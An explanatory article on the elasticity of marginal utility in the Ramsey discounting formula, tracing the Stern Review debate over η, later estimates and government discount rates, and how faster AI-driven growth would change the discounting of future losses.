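# The elasticity of marginal utility and the argument that AI growth will make the future richer

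## The Ramsey formula and the argument that the future will be richer

The elasticity of marginal utility, which economists write as η (eta), measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a 1 per cent rise in a person's consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar to that person by about 2 per cent. The number matters most in decisions that weigh costs now against benefits decades away. Economies have mostly grown, so people living decades from now will probably be richer than people today and suffer less from losing a dollar. This is the richer-future argument for giving future losses less weight. Economists have debated it mainly in relation to climate change, and are now discussing it again because artificial intelligence (AI) could make growth much faster.

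According to Dietz, Groom and Pizer, in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Climate Change to Our Children*, a common economic formula justifies paying only 5 cents today per dollar of benefit a century away. By that formula, sparing people a century from now a $1,000 loss, in today's prices, is worth only $50 today. This figure can come from a formula that gives full weight to the well-being of people not yet born, even though it may look like indifference to them.

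### Discounting well-being and discounting money

The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and added up enjoyment over all future time without discounting later years. He wrote that such discounting is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Later in the paper, he did consider discounting future enjoyment, using an example in which enjoyment a hundred years later counts half as much. But he warned against confusing this rate with the rate for discounting money. Someone who expects to spend more next year will get less out of an extra pound then, and so has a reason to discount the pound even while caring equally about both years.

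Ramsey's private view may have been different. In an after-dinner talk before the paper, Ramsey put the present value of the world's eventual cooling at "almost nothing". The economist Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, favours Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey used his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper.

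Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the modern formula does not appear in Ramsey's 1928 paper. Ramsey did have the main ingredient, an equation for how fast the value of extra consumption falls along the best path of saving. Later economists added a convenient way to express that fall.

### The utility function and its upper limit

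Let c be a person's yearly consumption and u(c) the well-being, or utility, that it brings. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the value of a little more consumption. The exact definition of η is −c·u″(c)/u′(c), the percentage fall in marginal utility for each 1 per cent rise in consumption. Most of the literature uses constant-elasticity utility, in which η is the same for rich and poor:

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

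Marginal utility is then c^(−η), so doubling someone's consumption divides the value of their next dollar by 2^η. Greaves (*Discounting for climate change*) attributes this function's popularity to mathematical convenience, and Dasgupta (2008, *Discounting Climate Change*) sees no obvious reason why η should stay constant as consumption changes.

Utility has an upper limit only when η is above 1. If η = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption. With today's consumption set at 1, utility today is −1 and growth can only raise it towards 0, so people gain less than 1 unit however rich they become. Halving consumption lowers utility to −2, a loss of 1 unit. A society with these values should therefore refuse a coin toss between half its present consumption and any fortune, however large. Ramsey also assumed a ceiling on enjoyment, which he called "Bliss". The Stanford Encyclopedia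 of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that this ceiling let him compare endless futures by how far they fall short of it, whereas a plain sum of enjoyment might be infinite.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose people consume c₀ this year and c₁ = (1+g)c₀ next year, where g is the growth rate of consumption. A planner adds up well-being over the two years but divides next year's by (1+δ), where δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. If the planner takes a small amount x of consumption away from people this year, they must receive an extra (1+ρ)x next year to keep the planner's total the same.

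1. Giving up x this year costs x·u′(c₀) in well-being.
2. Receiving (1+ρ)x next year adds (1+ρ)x·u′(c₁)/(1+δ).
3. Total well-being stays the same if the cost equals the gain, which gives 1+ρ = (1+δ)·u′(c₀)/u′(c₁).
4. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so u′(c₀)/u′(c₁) equals (c₁/c₀)^η, or (1+g)^η. Hence 1+ρ = (1+δ)(1+g)^η.
5. Take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of one plus a small number is close to the number itself, so ρ ≈ δ + ηg.

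The approximation gets better as the gap between the two dates shrinks, and in continuous time ρ = δ + ηg holds exactly. The result, ρ, is the consumption discount rate: the yearly rate at which an extra unit of future consumption counts for less. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists how to discount benefits to future generations. They agreed that the formula is a useful framework, according to the panel's summary, *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?*

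The two terms rest on different moral ideas. A positive δ gives people less weight because of when they live, which Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, likens to valuing the well-being of people in Asia differently from that of people in Africa. The second term, ηg, discounts gains to future people only because they are expected to be richer. As Gollier (2024) writes in *Discounting*, "We discount the future because we are inequality-averse". Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, points out that a planner could reach the same judgement by explicitly weighting gains to rich and poor people, with no separate discount rate for time.

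With growth of 2 per cent a year, consumption doubles in 35 years and quadruples in 70. Leaving δ at zero, a loss of $1,000 to the people of those years counts today as follows:

| η | Weight on a dollar after 35 years | $1,000 lost in 35 years | $1,000 lost in 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $500 | $250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $250 | about $63 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $125 | about $16 |

Economists debating climate policy have used values across this whole range. Adding a δ of 1 per cent would cut each figure in the 35-year column by about a further 30 per cent.

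The 5 cents per dollar can be explained in at least two ways. A planner with δ = 0, η = 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent gets a discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes a dollar a century away worth about 5 cents. This planner gives every generation's well-being equal weight but thinks that later ones will be much richer. A planner who expects no growth and sets δ at 3 per cent gets the same rate by giving later generations' well-being less weight, despite expecting them to be no better off.

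People often use r, the return on investment, as a discount rate because it can be observed in markets. Dasgupta shows that ρ and r are equal only when the economy is already on its best path. When they differ, Greaves advises asking how the money would otherwise be used. A project that returns more than ρ is better than consuming the money now, but it may still be worse than another investment that returns r.

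### When people become poorer

The derivation does not require growth. If consumption falls, g is negative and the wealth term lowers the discount rate. In Dasgupta's example, δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so ρ is −2 per cent. After 35 years, people consume about 30 per cent less than today, and a $1,000 loss to them counts as much as a loss of roughly $2,000 now. A planner who raises η out of concern for equality therefore gives future losses less weight if consumption grows and more weight if it shrinks.

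Some of Dasgupta's American friends find examples with shrinking economies unrealistic. Dasgupta replies that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa had negative growth between 1970 and 2000, and that a government there with a roughly correct forecast would have needed a negative discount rate. Ramsey regarded wars and earthquakes as the most serious omission from his 1928 theory, because they destroy the savings along with the interest.

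People can also become richer on average while losing something that money can't easily replace. Heal works out a separate discount rate for each kind of good, and the rate for a good that is getting scarcer can be negative even as total consumption rises. Greaves warns against asking people today what clean air or a mild climate is worth to them, then discounting the answer at the rate for consumption in general. If the environment is deteriorating, future people may value the same improvement more than people do now, despite being richer overall.

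### Three jobs for one number

In the formula, η measures how much a planner minds inequality between generations. *The Economics of Climate Change* (Stern 2008) explains that η also has two other roles in the standard model.

One use of η is to weigh inequality between people alive at the same time. Stern illustrates this with a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one in which some of the money is lost. If the richer person consumes five times as much and η is 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer does good even if up to 96 per cent is lost. With η = 1, the limit is 80 per cent. Stern expects many people to find η = 2 very egalitarian, and some to find even η = 1 rather egalitarian.

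η also measures aversion to risk. Suppose a person faces even odds of consuming $50 or $150. The average is $100, but with η = 2 the gamble is worth the same to them as a certain $75, and with η = 3 about $67. An extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, so gaining $50 adds less utility than losing $50 takes away.

Greaves finds nothing incoherent in a person who minds risk little and inequality a great deal, so a single elasticity may not capture both attitudes. Someone might also object to inequality because it causes envy or social exclusion among people who live side by side, and that reason has much less force between people a century apart. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality across space and inequality over time, and found that the three attitudes were only weakly correlated.

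The best argument for treating risk and inequality alike comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If you had to choose between societies without knowing which member you would be, inequality would be a risk you personally faced, and it would be odd to treat it differently from other risks. A survey can't refute this argument, because it is about what a rational chooser would do. But the survey does undermine the common shortcut of estimating η from how people handle risk and then using it to compare generations.

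Larry Selden, in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, in 1989, built utility models that use one parameter for risk and another for the spreading of consumption over time, instead of assuming that η covers both. The separation matters for policy because these roles can have opposite effects on how much protection the future should get. Under growth, a higher η gives less weight to the average future loss. But Greaves observes that it also gives more weight to poor regions and to scenarios in which the future turns out badly, and most of the harm may fall there. Whether a higher η favours more or less protection for the future is therefore an empirical question.

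### The two conditions

The derivation moved a small amount x between two dates and held everything else fixed, so the formula covers only marginal losses, meaning losses too small to change how rich the people who bear them are. It understates the harm from larger losses, because a large enough loss removes the wealth that justified the discount. For people who will be twice as rich as today, again with η = 2, the formula understates the harm by about 1 per cent if they lose 1 per cent of their consumption. The true harm is twice the formula's figure if they lose half, and ten times the figure if they lose nine-tenths.

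One of Stern's main objections to climate economics is that a discount rate applies to a particular path of growth, so a policy big enough to change the path also changes the rate. Greaves is less critical, arguing that even for a very large decision, the formula can show whether a little more protection would improve a given plan, and that repeating the test on different plans helps to find the best one. But to measure how much better one future is than a very different one, the planner has to return to the utility function and compare total utility.

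The second condition is that those who bear the loss exist and are richer than those who would pay to prevent it. Average growth doesn't guarantee this. In the climate case, Greaves notes, the people who pay would mostly be today's rich, while the benefits would go disproportionately to the poorest of present and future people. Suppose average consumption doubles, but the person who suffers the loss will consume a fifth of what the payer consumes today. With η = 2, a dollar of that loss has a weight of 1/4 if we use average consumption, but 25 if we compare the two people directly.

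The philosopher Derek Parfit objected on similar grounds to discounting poor people merely because they will be born in a rich age. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that future rich people could help them with less sacrifice than anyone can now. That is a fair point about who ought to pay, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. The future poor would also benefit only if the future rich did pay, and the behavior of today's billionaires gives limited reason to expect that.

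A person who never lives has no consumption level to put into the formula. Beard and Kaczmarek accept a background risk of extinction as a reason for a positive δ, since there may be nobody left to receive future benefits. They don't extend this reasoning to a risk that comes from the decision itself, for which the planner must count the full loss of well-being.

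## The Stern Review dispute over η, 2006 to 2009

In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led it, concluded that the world should spend about 1 per cent of its income a year on cutting emissions, because unchecked warming would cost far more. Stern (2026) calls that conclusion even stronger now in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*. Several economists rejected it at the time. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) groups their objections under the discount rate, the treatment of risk and the way the Review compared costs with benefits. The dispute over η grew out of the objections to the discount rate.

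Dasgupta set the Review's parameters beside those of two earlier books, by William Cline (1992) and William Nordhaus (1994). Cline, like Stern, wanted strong action at once. Nordhaus wanted controls that started gently and tightened over decades. The Review expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3 per cent a year, and with that growth rate Ramsey's formula gives:

| | δ | η | ρ | Value today of $1,000 lost in 100 years |
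|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | about $145 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | about $15 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | about $250 |

(Dasgupta's paper gives 2.05 per cent for Cline, but 1.5 times 1.3 is 1.95.) A loss a century away counts about one-seventeenth as much at Nordhaus's rate as at Stern's. The whole gap between their rates comes from δ, since both men set η at 1. Stern kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that something unrelated to climate policy wipes out humanity. His 0.1 per cent a year implies a chance of roughly 10 per cent per century.

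Nordhaus also gave Dasgupta figures from DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. With Nordhaus's parameters, a ton of carbon emitted today does about $13 of harm. Changing only δ to Stern's value raises this to about $150, and the Review's figure was about $310. Dasgupta inferred that the Review's conclusion came more from its ethics than from any new climate science. Stern answered with an experiment that kept the ethical parameters unchanged but replaced every uncertain quantity in the Review's model with its most likely value. This cut the estimated damage from 10 or 11 per cent of consumption to 3 or 4 per cent. The two results are compatible, and Stern held that both ethics and risk matter a great deal.

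### Dasgupta's saving test

In *Accounting for well-being* (November 2006), Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but objected to η = 1, which he thought showed very little concern for inequality. At that value, a 1 per cent loss matters equally whether a rich or a poor person bears it, so the present generation should make large sacrifices even for descendants who will be much better off.

Dasgupta asked how much a country should save. In his model, the country's annual output is a fixed fraction r of its wealth, which includes skills, knowledge and natural resources as well as machines.

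1. On the best path, ρ equals r. If ρ were lower than r, saving a little more would do good, and if it were higher, saving a little less would.
2. Hence r = δ + ηg, and consumption should grow at the rate g = (r − δ)/η.
3. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, so each year the country saves g times its wealth.
4. Output is r times wealth, so the share of output saved is g/r, or (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a 4 per cent return and Stern's δ, the results are:

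| η | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption | Years until people consume as much as they could have by never saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% | about 95 |
| 2 | about 49% | 1.95% | about 34 |
| 3 | about 32% | 1.3% | about 30 |

At η = 1, people would save 97.5 per cent of what they produce, and nearly a century would pass before anyone was better off for it. Britain was then saving about 15 per cent of its income. Dasgupta called the 97.5 per cent rate "patently absurd" and suggested an η between 2 and 3, or up to 4 elsewhere in the same paper. A higher δ would also have reduced saving, but it would have done so by giving people less weight because of when they are born, and he wasn't willing to do that.

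Dasgupta complained that the Review hadn't checked how a higher η would change the right amount to spend on the climate. He didn't claim that it would justify doing less. A higher η also gives more weight to outcomes that leave people poor, so the right amount could be more or less than 1 per cent of income.

### Technical progress and diminishing returns

The economist Brad DeLong replied within weeks that Dasgupta had left out technical progress. Arnold Kling, who quoted the reply on Econlib, illustrated it with an island where fruit trees yield 3 per cent more each year without anyone planting more. Islanders who know this have less reason to go hungry for the sake of future harvests. DeLong's figure for consumption, 77.5 per cent of output, can be reproduced from Dasgupta's numbers. At η = 1 consumption should still grow by 3.9 per cent a year, but technical progress supplies 3 points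 of that. Saving has to supply the other 0.9 points, which takes 22.5 per cent of output at a 4 per cent return.

Kling doubted that anyone could defend productivity growth as fast as 3 per cent without investment. Dasgupta rejected the idea that productivity could grow at all without investment. He argued that when wealth includes knowledge and skills, productivity rises only because somebody has invested in them. On that view, the research and schooling behind DeLong's 3 per cent are a kind of saving. But DeLong agreed with Dasgupta that η was the parameter to argue about, and thought the Review should have tried values from 1 to 5.

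Stern pointed to a model he and James Mirrlees had published in 1972, which has 3 per cent technical progress and diminishing returns to capital. With η = 2 and δ = 0, the best saving rate in that model is between 19 and 29 per cent, whereas Dasgupta's model gives 50 per cent for the same values. This was a good defence of η = 2, but the Review had used η = 1.

Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, ran Nordhaus's DICE model with the Review's original parameters. The optimal saving rate never rose above 32 per cent. In the middle of the twenty-second century it was 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under the parameters Nordhaus was using by 2009 (δ = 1.5 per cent and η = 2).

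Smith traced the 97.5 per cent saving rate to Dasgupta's assumption that capital never has diminishing returns. In the standard growth model, the return on capital falls as a country accumulates more of it, until saving more is no longer worth the lost consumption. The long-run saving rate then can't exceed capital's share of national income, typically about 30 per cent, however low δ is. In Dasgupta's model capital earns all the income, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. Smith pointed out that even if Dasgupta's capital includes human skills, the result holds only if every kind of capital has constant returns, which is hard to believe of machines and buildings.

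Dasgupta readily admitted that his model was artificial. He thought simple models were the right place to test an ethical parameter, because in a large climate model nobody can tell which assumption produces which result. He also held that a sound value of η should lead to reasonable recommendations in any possible world, even one very unlike ours. For someone who shares that view, the 97.5 per cent saving rate still counts against combining η = 1 with a δ near zero. But it's a weak objection to the Review's climate advice, which was meant for an economy with diminishing returns. It also relies on intuitions about saving that we formed by living in such an economy.

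### Reading η from markets

Nordhaus raised a separate objection in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), arguing that δ and η have to be chosen together so that they match observed returns and saving. Suppose investments return 6 per cent and consumption grows by 2 per cent. Under Ramsey's formula, δ could then be 4 per cent with η = 1, 2 per cent with η = 2, or 0 with η = 3. When Nordhaus ran DICE with δ at 0.1 per cent and η raised to 3, the recommended policy was close to his own gradual one, so someone could accept Stern's view of δ and still reject his climate policy.

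These pairs are equivalent only while growth stays at 2 per cent. If growth fell to 1 per cent, ρ would be 5 per cent with the first pair and 3 per cent with the last. Returns observed during steady growth therefore can't show which pair to use when growth changes.

The η that matches market returns also depends on which return is used. Quiggin (2006), in *The equity premium and the Stern Review*, put the historical return after inflation at about 1 per cent a year on US government bonds and 7 per cent on shares. With growth of 1.3 per cent and Stern's δ, matching the bond return takes an η of about 0.7, and matching the share return takes about 5.3. In the standard model η also governs aversion to risk, and for reasonable values of η shares should return at most half a percentage point more than bonds. Economists call the much larger actual gap the equity premium puzzle. A very high η could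 explain the extra return on shares, but it would also imply a return on bonds far above the actual one.

Quiggin objected that Nordhaus took a rate earned on risky investments and applied it to riskless income. He made a similar objection to Dasgupta's saving test, because there is no unlimited supply of safe investments at 4 per cent. Stern also thought that if a market rate had to be used, the return on safe bonds, which he put at about 1.5 per cent, was more appropriate. He argued that carbon prices would mostly reduce people's consumption, so the rates at which consumers save and borrow are more relevant than the returns on shares.

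A deeper problem with inferring ethical values from markets is that market rates aren't a collective judgment about what present people owe future people. Dietz, Hepburn and Stern (2008) note in *Economics, ethics and climate change* that the rich have more influence on market prices than the poor, and that people who haven't been born have none. Savers' impatience may also reflect their own risk of death, which is much higher than humanity's risk of extinction. A parent who favours their own children when saving might still want the government to be impartial. None of this shows that the market rate is too high.

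Dasgupta had more sympathy for Nordhaus's method, which he called "an interesting, democratic move", because it relies on ordinary people's choices about saving and their children's education. The philosopher John Broome replied that democracy also requires debate. Dasgupta doubted that taxpayers would welcome being told they debate too little. His own objection to the method was that the price of a fossil-fuel investment leaves out the harm from its emissions, so the investment can be profitable for its owner while making society poorer. He also thought Cline and Stern were inconsistent, because they had taken η from studies of consumers and δ from moral philosophers.

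The best argument on the market side is about consistency too. Kling observed that if it is a mistake to require returns of 2 to 4 per cent from investments that help future people, the mistake applies to every investment, and we should be saving far more in general, through schools and factories as well as lower emissions. Nordhaus's policy of investing where returns are highest and letting a richer generation pay for the climate later follows from this. Stern answered that the later generation might not be able to buy what it needs. Some of the damage is irreversible, and a healthy environment will become scarcer and more expensive, so a fund that has grown at 6 per cent may buy less protection than the original sum would buy today. This reply is strong for melted ice sheets and extinct species, but weaker for losses that money can make good.

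### What a high η implies about the poor today

If η measures aversion to inequality, it should also apply between people alive now. Stern's example of a transfer that loses money on the way can also be applied to real incomes. Stern cites a calculation by Anthony Atkinson and Andrea Brandolini for the United States, in which η = 2 would justify moving money from the fifth-richest tenth of the population to the second-poorest even if only 7 per cent arrived. Few American voters seem to want such transfers. According to Dietz and colleagues, even η = 1 would justify a transfer from the 90th percentile of US incomes to the 10th with a loss of up to 87.5 per cent.

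One of Dasgupta's own examples has the same problem. He compared a person living on $360 a year with one living on $36,000. At η = 2, taking $3.60 from the poorer person is as bad as halving the richer person's consumption, and at η = 3 it is as bad as cutting it by 93 per cent. Dasgupta suspected that not many people would accept even the trade at η = 2. He set the example aside because it ignores incentives: people may oppose large transfers because they expect everyone to work less, rather than because they think a dollar matters equally to rich and poor. That is a reasonable objection, but the saving test has a similar weakness, because its result depends heavily on assumptions about how the economy grows.

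Low spending on foreign aid is harder to reconcile with a high η. Dasgupta put average consumption in rich countries at about 20 times that in poor ones, which at η = 3 makes a dollar 8,000 times as valuable to the average person in a poor country, yet rich countries give very little. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked why they should then make sacrifices for the people of the future, and thought that helping poor countries develop now would do more good. Dasgupta answered that rich countries are causing much of the warming, so they owe its future victims something that they don't owe people whose poverty has other causes, such as bad government. This may be right, but it is an argument about responsibility and doesn't support any particular η.

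Within countries, people accept much more redistribution. In 1976 Stern estimated η at about 2 from British income tax rates, although he later stressed how much such estimates depend on assumptions about incentives. But governments usually add up a project's costs and benefits without giving the poor extra weight, which amounts to η = 0. Stern thought it potentially inconsistent for Nordhaus and the economist Martin Weitzman to use an η of 2 or 3 between generations without mentioning this practice.

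Perhaps no single value of η can pass all these tests. Dasgupta suggested trying utility functions in which η rises with consumption. Atkinson and Brandolini also thought a constant η was too restrictive, and suggested that η might be close to zero for people below the poverty line.

### Where the dispute stood by 2009

By 2008 Stern was inclined to use a higher η than the Review had. With η = 1, only δ reduces the weight of a given percentage loss over time, and with δ at 0.1 per cent a year the weight takes almost 700 years to halve. More than 90 per cent of the total effect on well-being in the Review's calculation therefore fell after the year 2200, far beyond what anyone can forecast. That share falls to about 30 per cent with η = 1.5 and about 10 per cent with η = 2.

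He also reported the kind of check Dasgupta had asked for. The figures below are the estimated losses from unchecked climate change, as a percentage of consumption every year. The rows differ in how steeply damage rises with temperature. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage with an exponent of 2 and multiplies it by eight with an exponent of 3.

| Damage exponent | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
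|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

In this model a higher η always lowers the estimated loss, so the richer-future argument holds on balance, but the size of the reduction depends on the assumed damage. Raising η from 1 to 2 removes two-thirds of the loss in the top row but only about an eighth in the bottom row, where the worst outcomes are bad enough to make people much poorer. Stern thought the Review had been too cautious about damage and had set η too low. Correcting both means reading diagonally down the table, where the estimated loss goes from 10.4 to 10.0 and then to 29.1 per cent. Every average in the table is well above the 1 per cent that Stern expected action to cost, although with η = 2 and the mildest damage the range of likely losses starts at 0.9 per cent.

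The saving argument was much weaker by then. Smith compared Stern's revised parameters with Nordhaus's, using η = 2 for both, so that only δ differed. The extra saving implied by Stern's δ changed the recommended emissions cut by an average of 1 percentage point. Nearly all of the policy disagreement came from how much weight Stern and Nordhaus each gave to future damage.

The participants still preferred different values of η. Stern thought many people would find anything above 2 unacceptably egalitarian, while Dasgupta thought 2 was about the lowest reasonable value. *Discounting and Welfare Analysis Over Time* derived a range of 1 to 2 from the principle that no generation should envy another. Better data could narrow the disagreement about damage, growth or the return on capital, but, as Smith pointed out, no empirical result can settle whether δ and η should describe how people behave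 or how they ought to treat their descendants.

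## Estimates of η since 2009 and discounting under AI growth

Economists have continued to estimate η since the Stern dispute. The best-known recent estimates fall between about 1.2 and 1.5, a little above the Stern Review's 1 and well below the 2 to 3 that Dasgupta suggested.

One method uses income tax. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. If η is 1, the tax should be flat, because losing 20 per cent of income costs everyone the same. If η is higher, a given percentage loss costs rich people less, so they have to pay a larger share. For someone who pays a share a of their whole income in tax and a share m of their next dollar,

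η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a).

If lawmakers want equal sacrifice from taxpayers, a tax system that takes 20 per cent of someone's income and 30 per cent of their next dollar implies an η of about 1.6. That assumption is the weak point, since taxes also reflect lobbying and worries about incentives.

Another method infers η from how saving responds to interest rates. When rates rise by 1 point, a household with an η of 1 saves enough for its consumption to grow 1 point faster, while a household with an η of 2 aims for only half a point. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) applied both methods to British data, along with one based on spending patterns and one based on insurance. It found the four results consistent with one another and gave a central estimate of 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, the official British value at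 the time. This is compatible with the survey by Atkinson and colleagues, in which attitudes to risk and inequality were only weakly correlated. Two attitudes can have the same average strength even if the people who mind risk most aren't the ones who mind inequality most.

Self-reported happiness gives a lower figure. *The marginal utility of income* uses six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The estimates are similar across these different surveys, ranging from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate is 1.26. However, they all depend on how steps on a happiness scale correspond to steps in actual well-being. Correcting for one likely bias of this kind lowers the combined estimate only to 1.24.

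In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and three co-authors asked economists for their values of η and δ. The mean answers were 1.35 for η and 1.1 per cent for δ, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026). The survey is not fully independent of the British study, since Ben Groom co-wrote both.

### What governments use

Spackman's *Government discounting controversies* (2011) described building discount rates from δ and η as fairly well established in practice, at least in Europe. Britain uses this approach and changed its numbers in 2026. The table compares the earlier values, from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, with those recommended in Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the Treasury.

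| | Earlier guidance | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| g | 2% | 1.5% |
| ηg | 2% | 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Risk adjustment | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The right-hand column adds up to 2.875 per cent. Freeman and Groom raised the total slightly after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidance and a survey. They put the plausible range for η at 1 to 1.5, and chose 1.25 partly so that the same number could also be used to weight gains to rich and poor people today. The Treasury had been using 1.3 for that purpose. With 1.25, a pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. The lower growth forecast almost cancelled out the effect of the higher η on the discount rate.

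On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury incorporated a new approach to discounting into *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for appraising public spending. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers had cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent and accepted 15 of a review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

In 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to set a default discount rate of 2 per cent and let agencies weight gains to rich and poor people using an η of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and bring back the 2003 version, whose rates of 3 and 7 per cent come from observed returns and don't require a value of η.

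### Putting AI growth into the formula

The British rates assume growth of 2 per cent a year or less, but AI could make growth much faster. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses growth above 30 per cent a year as its benchmark for transformative AI that remains under human control. Even growth of 10 per cent a year would make people about 20 times as rich in 30 years.

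In continuous time, a dollar lost t years from now counts e^(−(δ+ηg)t) today. With δ at 0.1 per cent, a $1,000 loss in 30 years has the following value:

| Growth | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $533 | $458 | $292 |
| 10% | $48 | $23 | $2.40 |

The choice of η matters much more when growth is fast. At 2 per cent growth, raising η from 1 to 1.5, the two ends of Freeman and Groom's range, adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate. At 10 per cent growth it adds 5 points, and the present value of the $1,000 loss falls from $48 to $11. The gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, which came from δ, was 2.9 points. Someone who expects an AI boom therefore has more reason to argue about where η falls in this range than about δ.

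### Losses that grow with the economy

The table applies to a loss that stays at $1,000 however rich people become. Many losses grow with the economy instead. A flood that ruins 1 per cent of a city's buildings, for example, does more damage in dollars once the city has become richer and its buildings more valuable. For a loss of a fixed share of consumption, the calculation changes as follows:

1. After t years, people consume c₀e^(gt), so losing a small share s costs them s·c₀e^(gt) dollars.
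2. Each of those dollars counts e^(−(δ+ηg)t) today.
3. Multiplying the two gives s·c₀·e^(−(δ+(η−1)g)t).

The discount rate for such a loss is therefore δ + (η − 1)g. At η = 1, growth does not affect the rate, because the loss grows as fast as the value of each dollar falls. Suppose people consume $50,000 a year today and about $1 million in 30 years, after growth of 10 per cent a year. Losing 1 per cent then would cost them about $10,000, which at η = 1 counts as $485 today. Losing 1 per cent today costs $500, and the $15 difference is entirely due to δ. At η = 2, the future loss counts as only $24. If η is below 1, faster growth makes the future loss count for more.

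Ye and colleagues' 2026 climate model, DICE-AI, shows how much this distinction can matter. It adds an AI sector to Nordhaus's DICE model. They set η to 1.35 and δ to 1.1 per cent, the mean answers from the survey of economists. They kept δ constant, whereas the discount rate in the latest version of DICE varies over time for reasons that would have been hard to separate from the effects of AI.

Growth in income per person in 2100 is 1.8 per cent without AI, 2.1 per cent if AI does about as much for growth as earlier information technology did, and 4.1 per cent if AI starts a new industrial revolution. Under Ramsey's formula, an increase in growth from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent raises the discount rate from 3.5 to 6.6 per cent for a loss of fixed size, but only from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent for a loss of a fixed share of consumption.

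Climate damage in DICE-AI is a share of output, and faster growth also increases emissions and warming. With weak climate policy, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 does $84 of harm without AI and $105 in the industrial-revolution scenario, even though the people it harms are much richer. With the best carbon price, the harm is instead lower with AI, at $36 compared with $69 without it. This is probably because the policy prevents most of the extra warming, while the future is still richer and AI still helps people adapt. The $36 figure also depends heavily on the discounting parameters, rising to $76 with Stern's values and falling to $29 with those Nordhaus used in 2016.

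DICE-AI also models automation as a rise in the share of income that goes to owners of capital. This weakens Smith's objection to Dasgupta's 97.5 per cent saving rate, because Smith capped long-run saving at capital's share of income. If machines could do all the work and nothing else was scarce, capital would earn all the income and its returns would stop diminishing, as in Dasgupta's model. In DICE-AI, however, capital's share levels off and people still work.

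### Uncertain and unequal growth

All these calculations treat growth as known. If it is uncertain and follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the discount rate becomes

ρ = δ + ηE[g] − η²var(g)/2,

where E[g] is expected growth and var(g) is its variance. The last term lowers the rate because an extra dollar is worth most in the futures where people turn out poorest.

The size of this term depends on how long surprises last. Suppose expected growth is 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and η is 2. If growth varies independently from year to year, good and bad years mostly cancel out, and uncertainty lowers the discount rate by only 0.18 points. If the uncertainty is instead about the long-run growth rate, an economy that grows at 2 per cent rather than 5 falls further behind the forecast every year. This uncertainty lowers the 30-year discount rate by 5.4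 points, from 10.1 to 4.7 per cent.

Freeman and Groom found something similar in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations were too small and too short-lived to justify much lower discount rates for the distant future, but uncertainty about the long-run growth rate justified a cut of 0.75 percentage points at a horizon of 100 years. Uncertainty about whether AI will transform the economy is of the same kind, but much larger.

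Dasgupta showed in 2008 that with enough uncertainty about future consumption, the calculation can't identify a best policy. When η is above 1, utility has no lower limit. If the variance is large enough, the expected utility of later years can fall towards minus infinity faster than δ shrinks it. Every policy then has a total value of minus infinity. This can happen even if extreme outcomes are very rare.

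A simpler example shows why average growth is a poor guide. Suppose there is an even chance that AI raises consumption twentyfold or leaves it unchanged. At η = 2, an extra dollar in the future is worth 1/400 as much as one today if consumption rises and just as much if it doesn't, so its average weight is about 0.50. A planner who used average consumption, 10.5 times today's, would give that dollar a weight of 0.009, about 55 times too low. Even if the possible rise were a thousandfold instead of twentyfold, the average weight would stay at about 0.50, because almost all of it comes from the chance that people don't get richer.

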